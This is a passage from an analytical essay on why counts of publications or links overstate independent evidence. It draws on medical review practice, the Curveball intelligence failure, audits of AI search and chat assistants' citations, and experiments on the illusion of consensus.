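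Medical reviewers go furthest in distinguishing the number of publications from the amount of evidence. The *Cochrane Handbook for Systematic Reviews of Interventions*, the standard manual for people who pool the results of clinical trials, requires them to group all the reports of one study and treat them as a single study. To find reports that belong together, reviewers compare trial registration numbers, authors, places, dates, treatments and numbers of patients. If they still aren't sure, they write to the authors. The handbook cites the ondansetron study by Tramèr and colleagues to warn that counting a study more than once can bias a review.

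Reviewers merge the duplicates instead of discarding them, because a later paper on the same trial may include side effects or longer follow-up that the first left out. The broadcaster's rewrite of the bridge story should be merged with the original for the same reason, since it adds facts about traffic.

Medicine is also the only field here whose readers routinely get the count. PRISMA 2020, a widely used standard for reporting systematic reviews, includes a flow diagram with separate counts of the included studies and the reports of those studies. For the ondansetron literature, these would be 70 studies and 84 reports. The number is meaningful because a trial is fairly well defined, with its own patients and often a registration number, and because reviewers assess each trial's quality separately. A news claim seldom has anything like a registration number, and reviewers may spend months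 on work that an AI summarizer would have to do in seconds.

### Curveball

Confirming a claim is harder for intelligence analysts than for journalists, because analysts often can't speak to the source and may not be allowed to know who he is. The best-documented failure involved an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence that Iraq was producing biological weapons in laboratories mounted on trucks, and that he had worked on the project. The Germans passed accounts of their interviews to a branch of the US Defense Intelligence Agency called Defense HUMINT, which circulated them to American analysts.

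In 2005, a presidential commission, the Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States Regarding Weapons of Mass Destruction, reported that Defense HUMINT had distributed almost 100 reports from Curveball between January 2000 and September 2001. The reports covered different details, but all of them were based on the account of one man.

Nobody on the American side had properly tested Curveball's account. The Germans refused to let US officers question him, and Defense HUMINT, which saw itself as a conduit, didn't try to establish whether he was truthful. One American met him in May 2000 to have his blood tested for signs of exposure to biological agents. The visitor thought Curveball had a hangover and was surprised to hear him speak English, because the Germans had said he couldn't.

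In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies concluded in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile plants to make them. According to the commission, the judgement about the mobile plants rested almost entirely on Curveball, and the agencies failed to make that clear to policymakers.

Other sources seemed to corroborate the claim. The Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, had brought the Americans an Iraqi defector who also described mobile laboratories. Defense HUMINT issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but it didn't withdraw his original report, and analysts used it again in the October estimate. Another asylum seeker had supplied a single report about transportable facilities, which he retracted in October 2003, after the invasion.

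Warnings about Curveball himself didn't get through either. In the autumn of 2002, a German intelligence officer told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator. Satellite images showed a wall where he had said trucks drove in and out of one of the sites. Analysts who believed him explained the wall as a temporary structure or an Iraqi deception.

On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell described the mobile laboratories to the United Nations Security Council and listed four sources: an eyewitness who was a chemical engineer and had supervised one of the facilities, a civil engineer, a third source "in a position to know", and an Iraqi major who had defected. The eyewitness was Curveball, and the major was the man in the fabrication notice.

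CIA officers finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, and two months later the agency concluded that he had made the story up. Investigators in Iraq had found that his employer fired him in 1995, around the time he claimed to have started work on the mobile laboratories. In 2011 Curveball, whose real name is Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, admitted to the *Guardian* that he had lied.

Powell's list is awkward both for those who want to display the number of sources and for those who would rather describe them. Powell did describe his sources, and "eyewitness" and "chemical engineer" made his argument sound stronger. His audience needed to hear that no American had been able to question the main witness about his claims, and that he was an asylum seeker with a reason to seem valuable. The case also casts doubt on AP's reason for sometimes accepting a single source. Curveball was a junior engineer,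 not the authoritative figure that AP also requires. But he offered an enormous amount of technical detail, which analysts found persuasive, and a fabricator with the right training can produce such detail.

### What analysts now have to disclose

Intelligence Community Directive 203, first issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, sets common standards for analysis across US intelligence agencies. The first standard is to describe the quality and credibility of the underlying sources. Analysts may need to mention a source's access to the information, motivation, possible bias and expertise, whether anyone has validated the source, how old the information is, and whether someone may be trying to deceive the people collecting it.

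Under Directive 206, analysts cite their sources in endnotes and add short descriptions of the factors that affect each source's credibility. They can also write a source summary statement, which Directive 203 strongly encourages. In a few sentences, it describes the strengths and weaknesses of the whole body of evidence and identifies the sources that matter most to the main conclusions. For the October 2002 estimate, an honest statement might have read: "Our judgement on mobile production depends mainly on one Iraqi asylum seeker. A foreign service controls access to him, and we have not been able to verify his account."

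That would have been more useful than a hundred endnotes. But it is only as good as the writer's knowledge. Analysts who trusted Curveball might have written a reassuring version, and the directives don't prevent that kind of mistake.

The newsroom rules and the intelligence directives have very different readers but call for much the same information: who the source is, how they could know, and what they might want. The independence of sources gets less attention than one might expect. The Post asks for it explicitly, while Wikipedia's editors and medical reviewers, who work mostly from published texts, have had to explain what it means in practice.

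Apart from the PRISMA diagram, hardly any of these norms call for a bare number. When journalists publish a number, they tend to describe the sources too. The Post's 2004 memo reprints a model from an article about the fighting in Mogadishu. The article was based on interviews with 19 Somalis (nearly half of them militia fighters), 30 US Army soldiers, and more than two dozen members of the American task force there. According to its note to readers, the two sides' versions largely coincided, but some accounts were impossible to verify independently. "More than 70 sources" would also have been accurate, but readers wouldn't have known that the matching accounts came from opposing sides of the battle.

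## What do AI news products show about their sources, and how accurate is it?

Readers of the Mogadishu article knew roughly who the 70 people were and which side they had been on. Someone who asks an AI product about the same battle would probably get a few paragraphs and a set of links. Many products also display a total, but what it counts varies by product.

Google's AI Overviews have 2.5 billion monthly users, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of their answers to medical questions. In May 2026 Google changed how links appear in these answers. Android Authority's *Google adds more deep-dive potential to Search topics in AI Overviews* (2026) lists five updates: links directly inside the answer, previews of the linked websites, highlighted links to publications the reader subscribes to, links to in-depth articles, and quotations from public forums. Readers can also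 spot links to outlets they have marked as favourites, as Google explains in *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content*. These changes make it easier to find a page worth opening, but they don't show which pages depend on each other. For example, a reader with three favourite newspapers may get three highlighted links to the same agency story.

ChatGPT and Perplexity also attach links to their answers. Perplexity puts small numbers in its text, like footnotes, that match a list of web addresses. Each entry in the list is a web page, so two pages from one newspaper count as two entries, as do two reprints of one dispatch.

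News apps that group coverage count outlets or articles. Ground News puts articles about the same event on one page, which in 2025 gave a total of "news sources" and divided them into left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning. These sources were outlets, so the total for the bridge story could have reached fifteen. The breakdown helps readers see who covers a story and who ignores it, which is the app's purpose. But if the agency's twelve clients include papers of the left and the right, it will look as if papers on both sides found the cracks in the bridge independently. Particle and Kagi News also group articles about an event and write one summary from them, and they too list outlets.

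Some AI research assistants count papers. Consensus, a search engine for scientific studies, has a meter for yes-or-no questions that shows what share of the papers it finds supports each answer. Counting papers caused the error with ondansetron, because the trial published three times would count three times. A review that pools twenty trials would count only once, and some of those trials might also be counted separately.

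So these totals count links, articles, outlets or papers, and none of them counts independent sources.

### How often the linked pages support the answer

Links to sources are of little use if the linked pages don't contain the claim. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) checked whether the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews supported the claims made there. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, they ran 55,393 trending searches through Google, and 7,583 produced an AI Overview. A language model split these answers into 98,020 claims and compared each one with the text of the pages the answer cited. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

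The cited pages supported 89% of the claims and did not mention another 7%. A cited page contradicted the claim in 2.7% of cases. For example, one answer described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, although its references explained that the spacecraft would only loop around it. The cited pages disagreed with each other about the remaining 1.4%.

The real failure rate may be lower than 11%, because Xu and colleagues did not check pages on YouTube, Facebook and other social platforms. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the answers that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5%. Weather forecasts also raised the measured rate, because the forecast pages had often changed by the time the researchers saved them. Google replied to the study that an overview sometimes draws on several pages, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. About half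 of the searches were about sport. Only 162 of the answers were about politics, and nearly 94% of their claims were supported, which is better than average.

The median answer had eight links and twelve claims. A claim passed the test if a single cited page supported it, so an answer with eight links could get a perfect score even if each of its claims appeared on only one page. Labeling that answer "eight sources" would overstate the number of sources behind each claim.

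Counting websites instead of pages would create other problems. AI Overviews cited YouTube most, with 5.5% of all links, followed by Wikipedia, Facebook and Instagram. Two YouTube videos may come from witnesses who have never met, but a count of websites would treat them as one source. It would also count two newspapers with different web addresses as separate sources, even if they have the same owner and share stories.

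Google's AI answers tend to cite reputable sites. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of expert and public ratings, the cited sites averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the ordinary results on the first page. However, the top three ordinary results scored slightly higher than the AI answers' sources for the same searches. Xu and colleagues also found little relationship between the quality of the sources and how many claims they supported. Reputation is even less useful for judging whether sources are independent of each other, since good newspapers also print agency stories.

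### What the broadcasters found

The best-known evidence on chat assistants comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. It accompanied the toolkit by Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist. EBU members and partners chose 30 shared questions that audiences had asked, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 organisations put them to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. At the time, free users got GPT-4o in ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash in Gemini. 271 journalists judged the answers, including 2,709 to the shared questions, without knowing which assistant had written them.

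They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers. Sourcing problems included links to pages that didn't support the text, claims that nobody could verify, and answers with no links. Significant accuracy issues, meaning errors that could materially mislead a reader, appeared in 20% of answers.

Gemini accounts for much of the 31% overall rate of significant sourcing issues. It had such issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would be about 18%. Gemini gave no link to any specific page in 42% of its answers.

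Some of Gemini's trouble may have arisen because the broadcasters began each question with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible". Gemini often credited the broadcaster by name but linked to another site or to nothing. Evaluators saw this in 54% of its answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. The report suggests the request as a possible cause, so people who ask without it might see fewer of these false credits.

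The broadcasters also have a stake in the result. The EBU (2025) announced in a press release that it was pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity and media pluralism. That is a reason to look closely at the method, but the findings are hard to dismiss as lobbying because the ratings were blind and every significant issue was checked a second time.

Their age is a bigger limitation, because the companies have since replaced these models and performance was already improving. Among answers that the BBC alone evaluated, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025, even though the BBC had switched from paid to free versions of some assistants. The EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no later round seems to have appeared. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks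 that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 45% and 31% figures in July 2026.

Some of the worst answers were about fast-moving stories. 47% of the answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 14% of those about where Elon Musk is from. Early death tolls change by the hour, and corroborating them is more useful to readers than corroborating Musk's birthplace.

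### Several links to one source

Many answers in the study show how a list of links can misrepresent the evidence. When the Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini cited two pages from the Kremlin and one from the Russian embassy in Ireland. All three presented the Russian government's account. They were a good source for the dates, but they left out that two changes to the constitution had allowed Putin to stay in office so long. A fourth page from the same government would have added little.

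Half the sources in a Gemini answer about what Nvidia is famous for came from Nvidia. Copilot cited only pages from FIFA, the tournament's organiser, in an answer about the 2026 World Cup that called the event historic for world football. An official site is often the best source for a fixture list, and one link to it is enough.

Other answers confused an outlet with the people it quotes. Gemini wrote of a "consensus from the BBC News and other health authorities" that the risk of bird flu to humans is low. The BBC was repeating what health authorities said, so a reader counting sources would wrongly count it as an independent one. The Georgian broadcaster GPB, which took part in the study, listed "fabricated or assumed consensus" among the faults of ChatGPT and Gemini.

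Sometimes the citations in an AI answer don't lead readers to the original source of a claim. One Gemini answer cited a Wikipedia page, without linking to it, for a claim about Elon Musk's appeal to extremist groups. The Wikipedia page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article in *Le Monde*. A reader could follow the claim through three steps and still not learn who first made it. In another case, Gemini supported a statement that Greenland is not for sale by linking to an earlier conversation with Gemini.

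Several outlets can also appear to confirm a quotation that nobody said. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as calling the American tariffs a "stupid trade war". He had actually called them "a very stupid thing to do". Radio-Canada's evaluator thought the mistake probably arose because several outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war. A program checking the quotation might well have found those outlets and counted each one as support.

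The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* sorts such failures into types. Those that bear directly on counting include irrelevant sources and an inappropriate number of sources, either too many or too few. Perplexity's list of 19 links, of which its text used three, is an example of too many. Perplexity also gave the Flemish broadcaster VRT nine links in an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, but referred to only three. The rest included articles about first-class train seats, Dutch power plants and a 2012 mumps outbreak, all of which a "nine sources" label would have counted.

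The remaining type is false credit for agency material, as in Perplexity's "According to RTBF". RTBF's evaluator often saw dispatches from Agence France-Presse (AFP) or the Belgian agency Belga presented as RTBF's own reporting. One wrong credit is slightly unfair to the agency. If the summary also credits a second outlet that printed the same dispatch, it inflates the number of sources, because "according to RTBF and *Le Soir*" suggests that two newsrooms reported the claim independently.

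Fixing all of these failures would not produce a count of independent sources. Under the toolkit's six-point checklist for good sourcing, an assistant should support every key claim with a source, and the sources should be relevant, contain the specific information, be easy to open, be credited correctly and come with disclosure of any partisan ties. None of the points concerns whether the sources are independent of one another. An assistant could link three reprints of one AFP dispatch, credit AFP each time and meet all six. An evaluator might still object that three links were too many, but the toolkit gives no rule for deciding that, and its example of too many links is about clutter.

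### Copies in place of originals

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a study from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, tested how well eight AI search tools identify news articles. In February 2025, researchers gave each tool excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers and asked it to identify the headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. They also often linked to a copy of an article when the original existed.

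Those error rates are mainly of historical interest, because the researchers ran each query once and few people use a chatbot to identify a paragraph they already have. How the tools failed still matters. Perplexity Pro cited syndicated copies for three of ten *Texas Tribune* articles, even though Perplexity had a partnership with the *Tribune*. ChatGPT linked to a *USA Today* story on Yahoo News, probably because *USA Today* blocked ChatGPT's crawler, the program that collects web pages, and Yahoo did not. If so, the block hid the original but not the copy, which could also happen to the local news site in the bridge example.

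A newer and larger audit of better systems, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. Each day, a language model wrote multiple-choice questions about details in fresh articles from six regional BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. One question was how many detainees had moved from Syria to Iraq, according to a named spokesman. Each chatbot received all 2,100 questions, with web search on and an instruction to cite sources.

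| Chatbot | Correct answers | Answers with at least one link | Answers with a BBC link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 98.3% | 6.9% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 88.1% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 84.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 96.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 97.8% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 86.2% | 0.0% |

These scores are impressive for news that was only hours old, but the multiple-choice format inflates them. When one day's questions were asked without answer options, average accuracy dropped from 87% to about 71%. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

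The chatbots that cited most often weren't reliably the most accurate. GPT-5 gave a link in nearly every answer and ranked fifth in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro gave links least often and ranked third. Six chatbots are too few to rule out a connection, but it would be unwise to take links as a sign of accuracy. Links per answer ranged from 1.3 for GPT-4o mini to 4.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, so even a source count that only tallied links would depend heavily on the product.

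The last column is the most relevant to provenance. Every question came from a BBC article, yet three of the chatbots almost never linked to the BBC. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, attributes this at least partly to law and licensing. The BBC tells AI crawlers not to access its site and has threatened to sue companies that ignore this, so a company that complies will cite the BBC less. Grok's high rate may simply reflect less scrupulous compliance. *Revealed*, an analysis by the British think tank IPPR, also found the BBC missing from ChatGPT's news answers and described the range of outlets in four AI tools as narrow and inconsistent.

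The chatbots still got most answers right, so they must have found the facts elsewhere. Suzgun and colleagues conclude that most of the models reach correct answers through "secondary or derivative sources". That may be a little too strong. A page with the same figure as the BBC could have copied it from the BBC, taken it from the agency the BBC used, or got it from a reporter who asked the spokesman herself, and the link looks the same in all three cases. Only in the last case did the figure reach the page independently of the BBC and its agency, and even then the spokesman may be the only original source.

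Checking for copies is even harder with the Gemini models because their citations were redirect addresses, which lead to the real page when someone clicks on them but which the researchers' software couldn't resolve automatically. An outsider who wanted to check thousands of Gemini answers would first have to open the links by hand.

### When the page is close but wrong

The Stanford audit also traced the causes of 1,497 errors. In 39% of them, the chatbot found no adequate page. In another 33%, it found a page on the right subject but with different details, and answered from that. Chatbots rarely misread the correct page once they had it, and such misreadings made up 3% of the errors.

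According to the BBC's Hindi service, Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant mariners, while English-language shipping sites put the figure at 10–12%. A chatbot that searched in English found one of those sites and answered 10%. Both figures may be defensible, since they can refer to different years or different groups of sailors. But a program that counted sources by checking only whether two pages were about the same subject would treat the shipping site as confirmation of the BBC's figure, even though the two figures conflict.

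Every chatbot was least accurate in Hindi. Accuracy in Hindi averaged 79%, against 89–91% in the other five languages, and this kind of substitution was a major cause. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited the English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. A link to Wikipedia puts readers another step away from the original source. In the EBU and BBC study, the Canadian broadcaster CBC also complained that assistants cite Wikipedia when they could directly cite the news organisations it draws on.

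Readers who distrust one chatbot often try another, but the Stanford results give two reasons for caution. The same wrong substitutions appeared in chatbots from all four companies, so two chatbots may agree only because both found the same English page. The chatbots also differed a good deal in which sites they cited for the same question. Grok relied on the BBC, and GPT-4o mini on Al Jazeera for Arabic news. If each chatbot displayed a source count, a reader could see "three sources" in one and "one source" in another for the same claim at the same time.

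The audit's questions all came from one broadcaster with an unusually prominent website, and less prominent news sites would probably fare worse. All the searches ran from servers in the United States, which may have made English pages more likely to appear.

### A magazine that never ran the story

In mid-July 2026 NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, tested how AI products handle claims that have no honest source. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each story, researchers from both organisations wrote a neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

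On average, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time, and they failed less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than the chatbots. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of theirs. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many answers marked as failures contained useful context and links. The test was small, with 30 questions about 15 stories, and all the stories were foreign propaganda, so the rates don't apply to everyday use.

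When the researchers asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the reported numbers "appear to originate from Chinese state media" and accounts linked to it, not from audited petition data. This shows that a current consumer assistant can sometimes trace a figure repeated on many sites back to its origin. How often assistants do this is unknown.

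The other answer came from Meta AI. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment there, it attributed the claim to a report in the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published such a report. Someone had made a video imitating the magazine, and pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread it. Meta AI's answer included a warning that it had found no confirmation from the French or Ukrainian government, but the warning first appeared in the sixth paragraph, under the heading "Context & caveats", and was repeated at the end.

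The answer attributed the claim to a single named outlet and included a caveat that official confirmation was missing, both of which a good newsroom would want. But the attribution was false, and it made the claim look more credible than an honest "I found this on several websites" would have. A count of sites would also have misled readers, because plenty of sites carried the claim. Even a system that could trace them all to one video would have had to recognize the video as a forgery before it could name the source correctly. The answer failed at even the simplest step, recording who made the claim, and deliberate planting of this sort creates further problems for any source label.

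### What a count would inherit

A developer might add a source count to an assistant by counting the links it already shows. For the bridge story, the assistant might list eight: five reprints of the agency's report, a Wikipedia entry that cites one of them, an old article about a different bridge, and a page on the ministry's website about road closures in general. It would then report eight sources for the claim about the cracks, which has only one.

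The developer could improve on this by checking each page against each claim. Xu and colleagues had a language model do almost the same thing, and its verdicts nearly always matched those of human checkers. The model also listed which cited pages matched each claim. This check would remove the old article and the ministry's general page, and the display would accurately read "six pages contain this claim". It would also have caught the mumps article in Perplexity's list. But the display would still count pages, including the five reprints and the Wikipedia entry.

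If the software could recognise copies, merging them would reduce the number of sources for the cracks to one. The closure is harder to count correctly because its second source is the local reporter, whose story isn't among the eight links. If the search never retrieved her story, or her site blocks the company's crawler, checking and merging won't find it, and the assistant would report one source for a claim that has two.

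So a count based on today's citations would tend to be too high for claims that many outlets copied and too low for claims whose best confirmation is on a small or blocked site. These errors don't cancel out, because a reader who saw "six" for the cracks and "one" for the closure would trust the official's unconfirmed remark and doubt the only claim that someone had checked in person.

The audits can't show how often this would happen because none was designed to count the independent sources behind a claim. They measured whether links work, whether pages support the text and whether answers are right. The nearest figure is probably from Metales and colleagues, who linked 18.9% of English news articles to a near-copy at another outlet. That figure describes the news in general, not the pages an assistant picks. An assistant that favours widely reprinted stories would find copies more often.

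## Do readers take repetition and citations as confirmation?

People often take repetition for confirmation, but less so when they can easily see that the sources overlap. Psychologists have tested this mostly with invented news articles and social media posts. If five of an assistant's eight links are reprints, readers may wrongly count them as extra support for the claim.

In the best-known test, *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil gave 240 people in the United States invented articles about the Japanese economy. Four articles predicted that it would keep improving and one that it wouldn't. Each cited a single expert, whose name appeared in blue underlined text like a link. One group of 80 read all five articles, each citing a different expert. Another 80 read the same five, except that the four optimistic articles all cited the same expert. The remaining 80, as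 a baseline, read only one optimistic article and the pessimistic one. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they agreed that the economy would continue to improve.

Readers who had seen four different optimists were 15 points more confident than the baseline group. Those who had seen one optimist four times were 13 points more confident, and the two-point gap could easily be due to chance. Repetition would not have made a reader who counted only the experts more confident, since the baseline group had also heard from one expert on each side.

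The readers had noticed the experts' names. Afterwards they could pick them out from a list of ten far better than chance, and those who had seen the repeated expert did best, perhaps because they had fewer names to remember. When Yousif and colleagues excluded the people who remembered the names poorly, the effect of repetition grew from 13 points to 16.

Five articles might persuade better than two simply because they contain more arguments. A further experiment therefore used student essays about a Swedish tax proposal, and every essay in favour covered the same six facts. The students were also unlikely to have checked the claims themselves. The results hardly changed. The table shows them alongside those of the other experiments, each of which had another 240 people.

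| What people read | Rise with four different sources | Rise with one source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| Articles on Japan's economy | 15 points | 13 points |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax | 12 | 11 |
| Articles on Japan, after which readers named the experts before giving a rating | 14 | 11 |
| Articles on Japan, counting only readers who had said that different sources are more believable | 20 | 14 |
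| Articles on a bear at a school | 23 | 4 |

Asking readers to name the experts first may have helped slightly. After the researchers excluded the highest and lowest fifths of the ratings, the repeated expert was less persuasive than four different experts, but still more persuasive than one whom readers saw only once. A second run of the experiment gave the same result.

In another version, people were first asked whether articles are more believable when each cites its own source or when all cite the same one. Half chose different sources, a third saw no difference and 16% preferred the same source. Even those who chose different sources became 14 points more confident when the articles kept citing one expert. Yousif and colleagues conclude that these people fell for the illusion despite knowing better. The 14-point rise supports that, but I wouldn't conclude that one repeated source raised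 their confidence as much as several different ones. Only about 40 of them were in each group, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of six points.

The bear was the exception. Four students who each claimed to have seen it raised confidence by 23 points, while one student who appeared in four articles raised it by only 4, which could be due to chance. Yousif and colleagues think people discount repetition when a claim is about something anyone could have seen, and are more easily misled when the truth is harder to know. If so, readers of the bridge story might sensibly ignore repeated reports that the road is closed. They would be more easily misled by repeated reports of the cracks, which all trace back to one source and take some expertise to judge.

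The paper also mentions a real example of false consensus. Other researchers had found that more than 80% of the climate-change-denying blogs they studied relied on one person, who claimed to be an expert on polar bears but had never done any relevant research. A reader who visited ten of these blogs would mostly have found the same person's opinion repeated.

### When the overlap is easy to see

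Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2022) point out in *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear* that readers of the Japan articles may have doubted that the four economists were independent. Economists often work from the same data. Such doubt could explain why four economists were no more convincing than one, but not why readers trusted one economist more after encountering him four times.

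Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022) tried to remove that doubt in an experiment that Alister and colleagues describe. They showed people social media posts about an invented election. Four posts predicted the same winner and a fifth disagreed. The four that agreed cited either four different polling companies or the same one, and people were more convinced when the posts cited four. But elections are an unusually easy case, because people know what a pollster does and how poll results bear on who will win. Readers are much less likely to know what four economists looked at before making a forecast.

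Alister and colleagues therefore tried a wider range of claims, such as whether narcissists are more politically engaged or perfect avocados are getting harder to find. About 110 people read four posts on each of 12 claims. The posts shared either four news reports about different studies or the same report four times. People moved towards the view in the posts, but they moved no further after four different reports than after one repeated report. The researchers also had a single user write all four posts, so that nobody would mistake four users for four sources, but this made no difference.

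Independence mattered only when the users explained how they had reached their opinions, with phrases like "Having read about this study". Even then the effect was small, and the statistical model that included independence predicted the ratings only marginally better than the model without it. For posts that opposed a claim, the effect seemed to reverse, with people's ratings moving further when all four users had read the same study. I would treat this as a hint that wording may matter, not as proof that the right phrase solves the problem.

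Averages can hide differences between people. Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity to Online Consensus Effects Within Individuals and Claim Types*, had each participant judge 60 claims, enough to estimate how each person reasons. Every post explained how its source had persuaded the user. About a third of the participants were influenced by whether the posts relied on different sources or the same one. Three quarters of that third found different sources more convincing, while the rest found several people relying on one source more convincing, and were swayed just as strongly.

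The later journal article, *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* (2025), reports on 78 American adults and 60 claims. Almost all the adults moved towards the majority view, and for most of them it made no difference whether the majority had used separate sources. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) found that only 23% consistently preferred independent agreement. A display that gave the number of independent sources without explaining why it matters would serve that minority but would not change how most readers judge a claim.

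Connor Desai and colleagues found that more people notice the difference between several experts and one repeated expert if the repetition goes on for longer. They had 132 people read posts about genetically modified crops, starting with one expert in favour and one against. Readers then saw three batches of three more posts in favour, bringing the total to ten in favour and one against. Some readers saw a new expert cited in every post, while others saw the same supporter cited each time by a different news outlet.

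After the first three extra posts, confidence had risen about equally in both groups. The balance at that point was four to one, as in the study by Yousif and colleagues, and the results agree. After that, confidence kept rising among people who saw posts from new experts but levelled off among those who kept seeing posts from the same one. The pattern was similar when another 146 people read posts that mostly opposed the crops.

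Repetition therefore seems to raise confidence in a claim only up to a point, at least in this setting. Confidence among readers of the repeated expert rose over the first few repetitions, then levelled off without falling. But both experiments used a single topic on which few people have firm views. The researchers also excluded people who failed a memory check, for instance by picking several experts' names after seeing only one supporter, so the results describe readers who had noticed who was speaking.

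A person who reads an AI summary sees one sentence about the cracks and a row of links, so she can't notice that the same official appears in ten posts. How firmly that sentence is worded depends on the language model that wrote it, which may itself have treated the copies as confirmation.

### Is repetition a sign of a trusted expert?

Some of this behaviour may be reasonable. If four journalists look for an economist to quote and all pick the same one, she is probably respected in her field. Yousif and colleagues raise this possibility, and Alister and colleagues make a similar point about social media, where each person who looks at a source and finds it worth sharing gives it a small endorsement. When Connor Desai and other researchers asked participants to explain their ratings, many said that an expert everyone cites must be especially credible.

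Repetition should then count for more when people chose the source themselves. Sulik, Bahrami and Deroy (2020), in *Social influence and informational independence*, tested this with cartoons. Their 200 participants guessed a mayoral candidate's chances, then saw the opinions of five townspeople who had been watching television news. In one version the five had watched four different channels, and in another four had watched the same channel and the fifth a different one. The researchers told some participants that the townspeople had picked the channel they trusted most, and told others that they had watched a channel by chance.

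Participants moved towards the townspeople's opinion by about the same amount regardless of how many channels there were or how the townspeople had come to watch them. This counts against the idea that participants were carefully working out which source the townspeople trusted. The evidence isn't decisive, because the contrast between two channels and four is fairly mild and each participant saw only one case of each.

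Sulik and colleagues also describe an experiment by Mercier and Miton (2019) in which people did discount shared sources. Three friends criticised a restaurant, and in one version each added that Peter had told them it was disappointing. People gave the friends' opinions less weight in that version. But participants may have assumed that in the other version, the friends had eaten there themselves. If so, they were discounting hearsay in general, and might have done so even if each friend had heard it from a different person.

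People generally seem to understand that an independent opinion is useful. Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch (2025), in *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, asked 465 people to imagine investigating a warehouse fire for an insurer. One expert, Eric, had already concluded that it was arson. Participants could then choose to hear from Robert, who had read Eric's report, or Jimmy, who hadn't. Most chose Jimmy, especially if all three experts worked for the same company or examined the same evidence. Yet when both Robert and Jimmy agreed with Eric, Jimmy's report didn't raise belief in arson any more than Robert's did. The study's design may partly explain this, because everyone read Robert's report first and then had to imagine that they hadn't.

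These people preferred independence when choosing a source but ignored it when updating their beliefs, much like the readers who told Yousif and colleagues that different sources were more believable. They seem more likely to have failed to apply a principle they accept than to have concluded that repetition signals expertise.

Familiarity probably plays some part too. Connor Desai and colleagues cite research in which people rated trivia statements as more truthful after seeing them repeatedly over two weeks, whether or not the statements were true and without anyone endorsing them. The effect weakened after five to ten repetitions, which fits the levelling off in Connor Desai and colleagues' own experiments.

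It is also usually sensible to trust people who agree. *How wise is the crowd* (Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,197 people in the UK. Participants judged informants who agreed with each other to be more accurate and more competent, even on questions about which the participants knew nothing. They did so less readily when the informants shared a systematic bias. This suggests that people can allow for other reasons why informants might agree, provided they know about them.

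The trusted-expert argument is somewhat persuasive for the Japan articles, where separate journalists appeared to have chosen the same economist. It is much weaker for reprints, because the twelve newspapers chose the agency, not the official. Readers who see twelve newspaper names and assume twelve editors each vetted the official are crediting him with endorsements he didn't receive.

### Do more links mean more trust?

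In all these experiments, people could read who had said what. An AI answer often shows only small numbers or icons, which readers have to open or hover over to learn anything about the sources.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, built a website where 303 people asked a version of ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some always got answers without citations, some got one citation and some got five. People trusted answers more when they had citations, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

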